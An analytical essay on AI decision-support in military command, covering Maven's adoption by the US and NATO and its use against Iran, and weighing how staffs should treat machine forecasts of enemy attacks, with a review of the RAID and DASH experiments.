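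Senior Pentagon leaders then promoted adoption through two memoranda. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's digital and AI office to enforce its existing rules on sharing data. He also told the armed services to keep catalogues of their data and how others can access it. On 9 March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. Feinberg described AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

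Doctrine and training came late. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services don't begin most of their work on doctrine, training and upkeep until they see that a system is a program of record, and that Maven had lacked formal training for this reason. By then the corps had relied on it for about four years. She also thought that Maven had grown quickly because it had so little structure, and that the new status might stifle it. Both points seem right, but they are in tension. Soldiers and developers can change a loosely run system every 90 days, but someone who joins the headquarters in the meantime may have only colleagues to learn from.

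A former senior defence official speaking to DefenseScoop asked whether Maven would remain a shared picture that suggests targets for people to review, or become the platform through which a headquarters commands and controls its forces. The official called these "two fundamentally different things". The difference matters because staff can ignore a display they don't trust, but would find it much harder to work around the software that carries their orders.

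From 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps made Maven Smart System accounts available to authorised people at every level of the commands covered, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Each command must name someone to lead the work. Officials said they would publish an updated implementation plan separately, so here too access came before at least some of the guidance.

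### Use in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, was Maven's largest publicly reported use. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Maven helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven was widely used against Iran and included Anthropic's Claude model.

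It is harder to establish how much difference the AI tools made. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write only that news stories and Central Command's statements suggest the tools made the high tempo possible. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security. A former official complained that people who had watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The speed of targeting also drew criticism, and a strike on a school in Minab was among the concerns. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

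The forecasting gap the war exposed concerned American munitions stocks rather than Iranian plans. Stanley said planners had needed a better way to match operations to a 90-day picture of their munitions. The Pentagon is now adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven.

### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025 and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). It then introduced the software one headquarters at a time. In August 2025, selected staff at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs NATO's large exercises, took a training course. By March 2026 the software was at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and a joint command in the Netherlands, with the command in Norfolk, Virginia, due to follow. Vice Admiral James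 Morley, the Norfolk command's deputy head, told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

Three months later NATO declared the system fully operational. It reached this milestone on 22 June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), and NATO's supreme headquarters announced it on 30 June. Accounts often date it to August because the Joint Warfare Centre republished the announcement on 12 August. The exact term, "full technical operational capability", is narrower than "fully operational". In *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026), "technical" means that the software met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. A NATO security board had separately approved the software for the classified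 network.

*Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people used the system at the Joint Warfare Centre, but some staff officers still resisted it. On 30 November Colonel Arnel David, who directs the roll-out, told Forces News for *Melting the frozen middle* that the generals and admirals were convinced and that the resistance came from his own peers, who preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint". He called their attitude dangerous. It may also be partly sensible, since they would have to explain a wrong output to a commander.

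### How much of this is prediction?

The public record of adoption is mostly about detection and targeting. In Stanley's demonstration, a user clicks on an object on the map, which makes it a "detection", and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and suggests which weapon or aircraft would suit the target. The user chooses one and sends the order, and no step estimates what the enemy will do next.

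| Function | What the software does | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Command's car-park alerts | Flags a change from the usual number of vehicles | Detection, from which staff may infer a move |
| Matchmaker | Proposes responses to a crisis | Plan generation |
| Maven's image analysis | Marks possible military objects | Detection |
| Maven's targeting workflow | Moves a target through approval and suggests weapons | Target nomination and plan generation |
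| NATO's Maven in a 2026 exercise | Automates the moves of the exercise's enemy | Simulation |
| Northern Command's pandemic work in 2020 | Forecasts supply shortages and virus hotspots | Prediction, but not of an enemy |

The last row, from Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, is the clearest case of forecasting on the list. VanHerck spoke of giving commanders "predictive information" about threats, but his worked example was the car park. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a system could highlight unusual enemy behaviour for a combatant commander and assess the risks. They give this as an example of what such software can do, and note that secrecy limits what they know about systems in service. Some headquarters may well have forecasts about the enemy, but the published accounts of Maven don't describe one with a time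 limit and a probability, like the brigade's 15 per cent, or report how often such forecasts were right.

Maven's success is limited evidence about predictive software, because a forecast can't be checked until the period it covers has ended. The soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was struggling with the weather could compare its output with the image in front of them. If attacks in a sector come on one day in a hundred, a 90-day development cycle will contain on average fewer than one attack, and the developers will learn almost nothing from it about the attacks their software missed. Improving a forecast by the method that made Maven better at finding tanks would require data from many sectors or several years.

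### Getting the data

Writing the software is usually easier than getting the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two jobs that AI could take on next, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning each day's air missions. They concluded that companies such as UPS and Amazon already run the kind of software needed. The military lacks a single current record of its own trucks, shells, aircraft and people. Much of this information is in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves.

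A small gap in the data can spoil a plan. In one example, a target requires four missiles of a certain type. The software finds a squadron with two free pilots and two suitable F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. But only the squadron has a record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, so somebody has to telephone and ask.

Units hold on to their data because they worry that others will misread it, find mistakes in it or ignore its limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable, but want data owners to help design the connection rather than refuse it. A Pentagon review called for common data standards about twenty years ago. Since then, the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but have made little progress on sharing data about ammunition, drivers, spare parts and qualifications.

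The military already does fairly well at sharing most of the reports a program needs to forecast an enemy attack, but it is worse at sharing the information needed to respond. A brigade might therefore learn early that an attack is becoming more likely and still need hours to find out which battalion has fuel.

VanHerck's experiments suggested a partial workaround. He said that others had concentrated on agreeing data standards before sharing anything, while his team had found that it could put data in a shared cloud unchanged and use software to determine who should see it. This works less well where the obstacle is permission to share data. In a coalition, each country has its own secrets and laws, and the main barriers are political or bureaucratic, according to *Coalition Operations*, a study from Georgetown's CSET.

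### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine has adopted such software in wartime. Its Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and open sources into a shared map, and a newer program, Marichka, works alongside it. PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, describes both in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI is reshaping the command support system of modern war"), an article on its website, 中国军网. According to the article, Marichka compares the two sides' forces, estimates possible losses and maps several courses of action for planning at brigade and regiment level. Commanders still choose the objective, the timing and the forces. Because the loss estimates depend on assumptions about how the enemy will fight, Marichka is closer to predictive threat information than anything in Stanley's demonstration. However, the account is second-hand and doesn't include how accurate the estimates were.

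Russia's Svod also combines sensor, drone and reconnaissance reports into a common picture, mainly for tactical commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, links its adoption to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. The essay cites the analyst Kateryna Bondar's view that Svod is less centralised than the networks the United States and other Western countries have tried to build. Russian command is traditionally highly centralised, but Svod is meant from the start to help officers near the front. Maven, by contrast, spread from a corps to the combatant commands and is now moving down to smaller Marine units. The published descriptions of Svod cover shared awareness and faster strikes, but don't establish that it forecasts Ukrainian moves.

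Chinese military writers follow these developments closely. The PLA Daily article, by two authors at China's National Defence University, opens with the U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments on machine advice. It also repeats a report that Israel hacked Iran's traffic cameras years in advance and used AI models to learn the routines of Iranian officials. Such routines can help an attacker predict where a person will be, but that is far easier than predicting an army's next operation. The article describes a common model in which AI works through the options and a human makes the final decision. It warns that fast algorithms also spread mistakes quickly, and calls for human checks and a traceable chain of responsibility.

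A companion article, 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The U.S. military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"), is respectful about Maven's reach but lists its weaknesses. It says the system recognises objects less accurately under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and can produce more information than a commander can absorb when operations move quickly. It gives no test figures. Both articles are about other countries' systems, so they are better evidence of what Chinese officers are studying than of what Chinese headquarters use.

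## What changes when information is anticipated, not observed?

The brigade's staff has a well-practised routine for the drone operator's report of vehicles at the crossing. The staff needs to handle the 15 per cent forecast differently, because it describes something the enemy hasn't yet done and may not have decided to do.

### Checking a report and checking a forecast

Armies confirm a report by comparing it with others. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), a manual for intelligence analysts, recommends sending information from a single source first to a team that sees every kind of reporting and can try to corroborate it. A commander who can't wait may act on the raw report but should know the risk.

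The staff can check only the present facts behind the forecast. If the vehicles turn out to be tractors, the forecast loses some of its support. If they are bridging trucks, the forecast is better supported, but the attack remains unconfirmed.

Reconnaissance is more useful once an enemy has committed to a plan. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3* (2021), a manual on working out what an enemy could do, borrows an example from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of a British platoon guarding a river crossing against the Boers. A Boer intelligence officer lists the ways the platoon's leader might defend the crossing, in order of probability, then asks for reconnaissance of the riverbed and a nearby village to find out which one the British have chosen. Scouts can see the platoon's trenches once they are dug. But if a brigade waits to confirm a predicted attack until its drones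 can see assault boats in the water, it loses most of the warning time the prediction gave it.

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which more information can solve and whose answers analysts can check, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and which analysts can only predict. Its example of a puzzle is where the enemy will attack, which troops can answer by looking for tanks and radio transmissions. That seems too optimistic. Finding the tanks is a puzzle, but if the enemy commander is still choosing between two sectors, sensors cannot determine where the attack will come because it has not been decided.

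The staff may not learn much afterwards either. If the brigade reinforces the sector and no attack comes, the enemy may have planned one and called it off after seeing the reinforcements. As Dstl points out, people rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently.

### How a warning expires

Both messages lose value with time. The drone report becomes outdated because vehicles move. The forecast loses value as its 24 hours run out, and it is useful only while the brigade still has time to respond.

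Suppose a forecast at 6 a.m. gives a 15 per cent chance of an attack in the next 24 hours, equally likely at any hour, and the reserve battalion needs six hours to reach the river. If the commander orders it to move at once, it protects the sector from noon, and the chance of an attack between then and the next 6 a.m. is about 11 per cent. If the commander waits until 6 p.m. and there is still no attack or new sign of one, the battalion arrives at midnight, and the chance of an attack in the remaining six hours is about 4 per cent. By then, a screen that still shows the morning's 15 per cent is misleading.

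The U.S. Army tells analysts to work out beforehand when the commander will need an answer and when the information will stop being useful for the decision. It also sets how far ahead each level of command should look. Corps analysts support future operations by assessing the next 96 to 168 hours, while analysts at a theatre army, which covers a whole region, look beyond 168 hours. Large forces take longer to move, so their commanders need earlier warning. But forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, so the headquarters commanding the largest forces have to rely on the least accurate forecasts.

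### Hidden assumptions and missing witnesses

The vehicles are at the crossing whatever the brigade does next, but the forecast depends on assumptions about the brigade's own behaviour, for instance that it will keep holding this sector as thinly as it has in recent weeks. The U.S. Army tells intelligence staffs to consider how friendly actions may affect enemy actions, and to revise their estimates of enemy movements when they test friendly plans in a war game. A commander who has already decided to move the reserve into the sector needs to know whether the 15 per cent forecast includes that move.

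Staff officers can also question the drone operator. The Army's questions for judging a report include who wrote it, whether the information is first-, second- or third-hand, and whether a different kind of source supports it. A program may have produced the 15 per cent by combining hundreds of reports, using weights it learned from earlier fighting. An engineer may be able to explain the method, but nobody saw what the software is predicting.

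Forecasts make it easy to count evidence twice. An officer might take a drone report as independent support for a forecast when the software has already used that report to produce it. Analysts call this circular reporting, and the Army tells them to flag it. They can do that only if the software lists its inputs. A better check is to run the forecast again without the drone report. If the forecast probability falls from 15 per cent to 3, the report accounted for most of it.

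Dstl says analysts often compare a system's answer with answers from other sources, and so learn about the system as well as the world. If they can't see how the system reached its answer, they trust it less and the work slows down. Dstl thinks AI can cut some decisions from days or weeks to minutes, but that people will use part of the time saved to work out why the software gave its answer.

### What the staff does now

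Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond to the four steps of the OODA loop. They define prediction as filling in missing information, and judgement as deciding what outcomes are worth. Their argument comes from economics, where cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, when prediction gets easier, organisations make more predictions, and for each one somebody has to decide how much the possible outcomes matter.

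They expect software to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to do best where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. They place intelligence and planning in between, with plentiful data but difficult judgements, and recommend that people and software share that work. The brigade's case is harder because it has plenty of data about trucks but very few past attacks to learn from. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) warn that war may lack both good data and clear judgement.

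At the brigade, the software takes over part of projection, the third level of situation awareness. Staff officers spend less time estimating the chance of an attack and more time testing the software's estimate. They can start with the Army's key assumptions check, in which analysts list what must be true for a conclusion to hold and ask what would undermine it. The Army wants them to do this as a group because analysts can't effectively check themselves. The brigade might list the assumptions that the enemy still needs bridging trucks to cross and that radio silence means the same thing it did last year.

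The staff needs evidence that helps it choose between rival forecasts. The trucks could mean an attack here, a feint to draw off the reserve, or an exercise. More photographs of trucks won't help, because trucks would be present in all three cases. In analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation and discard evidence that doesn't help them choose. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it. Live ammunition stacked at the riverbank would count against an exercise, and artillery moving towards the next sector would count against an attack here. The staff should therefore use the drone to look for ammunition and guns.

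The third job is preparing for more than one outcome. The U.S. Army tells staffs that it is "impossible to predict" which course of action an enemy will choose. The commander therefore approves a plan that suits the most likely course but includes options for the others. In this sector, the most likely course, at 85 per cent, is that nothing happens, and the most dangerous is the attack.

*Determining possible avenues of approach using ANTS*, a 2003 paper, describes a program that predicts an enemy's routes by simulating the choice from the enemy's position, without assuming that the enemy knows where everything is. The program is meant to suggest routes to an analyst, who can also ask what would happen if the enemy suddenly learned something new. A staff preparing for several outcomes would probably find this more useful than a single percentage. *AI in support of complex decision making*,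 a presentation by the retired general Desclaux (2019), ties the commander's information requirements to cues and triggers that software looks for in incoming documents, so that when a cue appears, the staff already knows which decision it affects.

Preparation also protects a brigade against events that no forecast included. *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents* (2020) distinguishes prediction, which means guessing future states from extensive training, from anticipatory decision making, which means preparing for situations nobody has seen before. It also cites research showing that many command and control systems overestimate their ability to react. Even a good forecast won't make up the difference if a battalion that should reach the river in six hours takes nine in the dark.

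How much of this the staff can do depends on the time available. According to *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), how people and AI work together depends on the task, the timescale of the decision and the certainty of the information. A commander with ten minutes to decide may have only the 15 per cent figure and whatever rule the headquarters agreed on earlier.

### How much probability is enough?

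Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider somebody who can pay a cost C for protection against a loss L. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without protection is p × L, so protection is worth buying when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose that moving the reserve battalion causes the brigade a loss of 1 unit, in fuel, fatigue and work left undone, but prevents a loss of 20 units if the enemy attacks. The threshold for moving it is an attack probability of 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. At 15 per cent, moving it prevents an expected loss of 3 units, three times the loss it causes, so the commander should reinforce.

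Now suppose that a ceasefire is in force and the commander could instead strike the trucks before they are used. If an attack really is coming, the strike does 1 unit of good. If the trucks are there for an exercise, it kills people who weren't about to attack and may restart the war, which does 9 units of harm. Striking makes sense only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, or p > 0.9

The same 15 per cent warning therefore justifies reinforcing but falls far short of justifying a strike. This calculation compares harms; it doesn't determine whether a strike would be lawful. More accurate software wouldn't change either threshold, because both depend on what the commander stands to gain and lose.

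Moving the battalion can be worthwhile even when the forecast is fairly inaccurate. If attacks follow only 6 per cent of the "15 per cent" warnings, the move is still just worthwhile. The decision is more sensitive to the losses the move would cause or prevent. If moving the battalion leaves another sector with an extra 2 per cent chance of losing 20 units, that adds 0.4 units to the expected loss from moving and raises the threshold to 7 per cent. If instead the battalion could prevent only half the loss at the river, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

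Palmer and Richardson judge a forecast by how much it improves decisions. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that gives only the base rate scores 0. The table applies their method to the warning system described earlier, which catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of days without an attack. It shows the total cost over 1,000 sector-days if each move costs 1 unit and each attack on an unreinforced sector costs 20.

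| Policy | Quiet front (10 attacks) | Active front (100 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Never reinforce | 200 | 2,000 |
| Always reinforce | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reinforce after a warning | about 79 | 335 |
| Reinforce with perfect foresight | 10 | 100 |
| Value of the warnings, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

On the quiet front, most warnings are false, but acting on all of them still reduces the loss by about 60 per cent. On the active front, a commander without forecasts should always reinforce, so the system helps mainly by identifying days when the reserve can stay where it is.

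Palmer and Richardson also compared a yes-or-no forecast with one that gave probabilities, using European rainfall in the summer of 2014. The yes-or-no forecast had no value for users whose protection was either very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. The probabilities were useful to a much wider range of users. The brigade's two decisions are close to those two extremes, at 5 and 90 per cent, so a screen that showed only "attack likely" or "attack unlikely" could serve both badly.

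Putting numbers on losses is harder in war than in weather decisions. Someone has to weigh tiring a battalion against soldiers' deaths, and two competent commanders might reasonably value the loss at the river at 10 and 40. Doing the calculation at least makes them state that difference, but it is easier when there is time than in an emergency. Dstl describes research on firefighters and surgeons, who recognise a situation from experience and imagine how an action would turn out, without assigning probabilities to the options. Officers under fire probably do much the same, which is a reason to work out thresholds in advance.

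### Who sets the alert threshold?

A headquarters also has to decide when the software should alert anybody. If an administrator sets the brigade's software to send no alerts for forecasts below 20 per cent, perhaps to spare the night shift, the commander never sees the 15 per cent forecast. The administrator has in effect decided against reinforcing, possibly months earlier and without knowing where the reserve would be.

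Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if people can define precisely, in advance, when to act, one judgement can cover many cases, and decisions tend to move to the top of the organisation. If each case is different, more people further down have to use their judgement. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to a clear treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes varies with the patient. Reinforcing a sector is more like treating diabetes. Moving a rested battalion along a good road takes little effort, but moving the same battalion after two nights of marching may take three times as much, which would raise the threshold for moving it from 5 to 15 per cent.

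Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wants people to continuously influence framing, thresholds and intent, as well as approve the final decision. The essay does not test the idea, but the brigade example supports it. Commanders already approve the list of questions their intelligence staffs must answer. They could approve the alert thresholds at the same time and revise them when the reserve moves.

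The best alert threshold may also be higher than the one the cost-loss rule gives. Roulston and Smith (2004) adjusted the rule because people ignore warnings after too many false alarms. When they do, issuing fewer warnings, at a higher probability, can prevent more harm. A brigade could instead use two thresholds, with a message to the watch officer at 5 per cent and an order that wakes the battalion at a higher probability. The watch officer would then have to be willing to wake the commander for a forecast that is probably wrong.

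### Looking again, moving and deterring

The best argument for prediction is that it gives commanders time to take cheaper, more reversible measures. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three Northern Command experiments, told Air Force Magazine that a commander who first detects a cruise missile over North America can only react. An alert about unusual traffic at an enemy bomber base might come early enough for the commander to try to deter the launch. General VanHerck told the magazine that surrounding the continent with defences would be unrealistic and unaffordable. According to The War Zone, the options he described to reporters included moving forces and sending messages to deter an adversary.

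The experiments support this only in part. Air Force Magazine reports that the first three mainly ran the software on data from competitors' past activity. Those runs could show only that signs were present before events people already knew about.

Reversible measures suit uncertain warnings because the commander can stop when the evidence changes. At the river, the brigade could begin with another drone flight, counted as a loss of 0.1 units. Suppose the enemy stacks ammunition near the bank before 80 per cent of attacks and on 10 per cent of other days. Finding ammunition would raise the forecast probability of attack from 15 per cent to about 59 per cent. Finding none would lower it to about 4 per cent, just under the threshold for reinforcing. Flying the drone first and moving the battalion only if it finds ammunition has an expected loss of about 0.9 units, compared with 1 for moving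 at once and 3 for doing nothing.

Looking first is only slightly better than moving at once, because the drone would miss the signs of one attack in five. If the flight delayed the battalion by several hours, moving at once would be better. The commander can avoid much of that delay by ordering the battalion to pack and refuel while the drone is in the air.

A commander can pull a battalion back from the river but cannot undo a strike. Reversible measures still have drawbacks. Soldiers who stand to every night get tired, and moving a reserve reveals its position to the enemy, who may also read the move as preparation for an attack.

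### Haven't commanders always acted on estimates?

Military officers were predicting enemy actions long before AI. The Boer intelligence officer in Swinton's story, working without a computer, ranked the possibilities, included an unlikely one because it was dangerous, and looked for evidence to choose between them. Enemies were already free to choose what to do, warnings soon went out of date, and commanders had to weigh the possible harms of their decisions.

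Observed information isn't certain either. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* opens near Bakhmut, where a brigade intelligence officer studies enemy markers labeled with threat levels and confidence scores. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, software that labels a blurred shape as a tank is also making a prediction, because it fills in missing information. An uncertain identification and a strong forecast could have the same confidence score. They call for different responses, though, because a second sensor may confirm what the shape is, but the enemy can still change its plans for tomorrow.

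AI changes who makes the estimates and how many there are. The Boer commander could ask his intelligence officer why he had ranked the village second. With AI, a brigade commander may have a more accurate figure but nobody in the room who can explain it. Somebody else may have set the threshold for displaying it before the battle began. Software that updates forecasts for 40 sectors every hour produces 960 forecasts a day, and a staff could examine perhaps a handful of them with the care that the Army's manuals recommend.

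## Do predictions and machine advice improve command decisions?

In theory, a commander who follows a reasonably good forecast loses less than one without a forecast. Real commanders may misread a forecast, ignore it or act on it too late, so only experiments can show whether forecasts improve their decisions. The most direct early test used RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), the game-search system that DARPA funded from 2004 to 2008.

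### RAID against a four-person staff

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005 that used simulated street battles of about two hours each. The friendly side, Blue, had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles. The enemy, Red, had 20 teams of three, armed with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. Blue had to attack a target, defend buildings or withdraw to a rally point, sometimes after rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft.

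Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics they liked. The same person commanded Blue in both games of each scenario, which were several days apart. In one game the commander had a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts, and in the other RAID replaced the staff. The order varied, and Red's players couldn't tell which version they were facing. Every 15 minutes the organisers paused the battle and gave the commander new predictions and recommendations.

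RAID had two modules. The Adversarial Reasoning Module predicted what Red would do over the next 30 minutes. One part used a Bayesian network to infer each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour. Another part searched through moves and countermoves to predict where each team would go and where firefights would break out. Red's best move depends on Blue's, so the module also recommended moves for Blue. The Deception Reasoning Module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces. A new forecast took two minutes on average and five at most.

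In one game, RAID labelled an enemy team on Blue's flank "cowardly". The commander decided not to reinforce the flank and kept advancing, and the enemy team never attacked.

RAID was clearly better at predicting movement. On average, the staff's predictions of enemy positions were off by about twice the distance that RAID's were, and in some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. RAID and the staff generally identified the same demoralised enemy teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. Red attempted nine feints, of which RAID detected four and the staff three, a difference Ownby and Kott acknowledge is too small to mean much.

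The battle scores, which combined mission progress, enemy killed, and friendly and civilian losses avoided, were much closer. Commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment's nine pairs, they averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and the standard deviation was 10 points.

If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would still do better in at least 11 of 18 pairs by chance about 24 per cent of the time (one-sided sign test). Ownby and Kott report the scores' statistical significance as 81 per cent, which appears to mean that luck alone would produce such a gap about one time in five. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or less. If the 10 points describe how much the difference between paired scores varied, a reliable test of a 3.2-point advantage would need about 60 pairs.

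RAID's forecasts were much more accurate than the staff's, but the experiments don't establish that these forecasts helped commanders fight better. Ownby and Kott overstate their results when they claim statistically significant evidence that RAID was at least as effective as the staff.

The design limits the result further. Ownby and Kott write that both sides had complete and accurate information about where everybody was, "much like a chess game". This was partly to keep the problem manageable for immature software. The deception module therefore had no hidden forces to find, and neither RAID nor the staff had to deal with missing or false reports.

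Blue commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out, so the scores measure the forecasts and the advice together. In interviews, the commanders credited both, saying that RAID predicted enemy movements better and helped them time their own. Following the advice may have made the forecasts more accurate, because RAID predicted Red's moves assuming that Blue would make the recommended ones.

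The four-person staff was also an unusual comparison. Ownby and Kott say a commander at this level, below a battalion, wouldn't normally have a dedicated staff during a battle. The useful comparison for a real company commander would be between fighting alone and fighting with RAID, which the experiments didn't include. If the software really can match four experts, it would be valuable to a commander who has none.

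### When most of the enemy was hidden

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes later RAID games in which Blue no longer had complete information and began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of Red's force. To score each estimate, the researchers drew a circle around every estimated enemy position and enlarged all the circles until they contained half of the actual positions, so a smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 50 metres or less for 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates and 9.6 per cent of the staff's. Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less, while the same share of the staff's were within 115 metres.

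RAID was therefore still more accurate than the staff under more realistic conditions, but these estimates were of where Red's teams were at that moment. Finding a hidden team is closer to detection than to predicting what the team will do next. Part of the staff's error may also have come from delay, because RAID's estimates covered every minute of the battle, while the staff had to enter theirs on a form and produced new ones about every 15 minutes. Kott and Milks also point out that the measure considers only the better half of each estimate. A stricter measure might have given a different result.

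The published results on forecasts are vaguer. Alexander Kott, who managed the programme, wrote about the later games in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008). He reports that RAID's predictions, which covered ten minutes to two hours ahead, were "comparable" to the staff's and occasionally much more accurate, but he gives no error figures or battle scores. The programme's original goal for its third phase was to predict at least five hours ahead.

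The staff may also have been easy to outperform. Colonel Joe Moore, who had commanded the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center, told Kott that units training there could rarely predict his force's positions or intentions.

Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) reviewed the whole programme in *Kinetic and Cyber* and found that commanders with more accurate estimates of Red's position and intent tended to get better battle scores. This suggests that accuracy matters, although a predictable enemy is easier both to locate and to beat, which may partly explain the result. They attributed the staff's errors mainly to officers applying a pattern they had learned earlier and discounting evidence against it, which led to gross errors when Red tried something new.

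Staffs that conferred more also produced worse estimates. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring used up attention. Another possible explanation is that confusing battles gave staffs more to confer about.

A second DARPA programme from the same years shows why better information may not lead to better decisions. Soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles with plentiful sensor data. The side with more information tended to win, but commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time and overestimated how complete it was. More than half of their decisions were about collecting more information. Commanders who misread what sensors have already found could also misread a forecast.

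In August 2007, a company commander at Fort Dix also used RAID from a vehicle during an exercise with live forces. Kott reports encouraging feedback from the soldiers but no measure of accuracy or results. A later version, LG-RAID, sent warnings to the handheld devices of small-unit leaders when their soldiers approached a place where the software estimated an enemy might be waiting.

*Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) concludes that soldiers rated LG-RAID as reducing the likelihood of surprise. The ratings came from a questionnaire answered by 11 soldiers, with no comparison group. The score for "prevention of tactical surprise", 4.27 out of 5, came from asking whether the estimated threat's location was easy to understand. Soldiers could understand that location and still be surprised by an attack from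 somewhere else. When soldiers in the trial moved deeper into the woods and lost radio contact, their devices kept showing the last analysis they had received, however old it was.

### Thousands of plans in an hour

The U.S. Air Force held DASH 2, one of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming experiments, in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that accuracy was "on par with human performance".

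In DASH 3, the tools had the harder task of generating whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, cyber support and suppression of air defences it would need. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, says the best system's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans passed.

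The table also includes figures that Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| | DASH 2: choosing weapons | DASH 3: planning operations |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
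| Number of options | 10 from software, 3 from people | No count published |
| Valid options from people | No figure published | 48 per cent |
| Valid options from software | "On par" with people | 97 per cent (best system) |

General Claude was impressed by the speed but said that the software's plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can block the weapon's sensor. An officer would find such an error much harder to notice than a plan to send a submarine to attack a tank, because the aircraft and weapon would be suitable in clear weather.

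Such errors matter more when software produces many plans. DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 for each. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check an hour's output. Henley also reports that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Someone had to find the fault before it could be corrected.

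The 97 per cent figure also calls for caution because it is the best system's score, while the 48 per cent describes people's typical performance. Picking the best performer after a test tends to overstate its ability, especially if each system produced only a few plans. Henley doesn't report how many plans the judges assessed, or whether they knew which ones came from software. Much of the simulation also lacked weather, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed the kind of mistake the general described. However, Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) and saw none.

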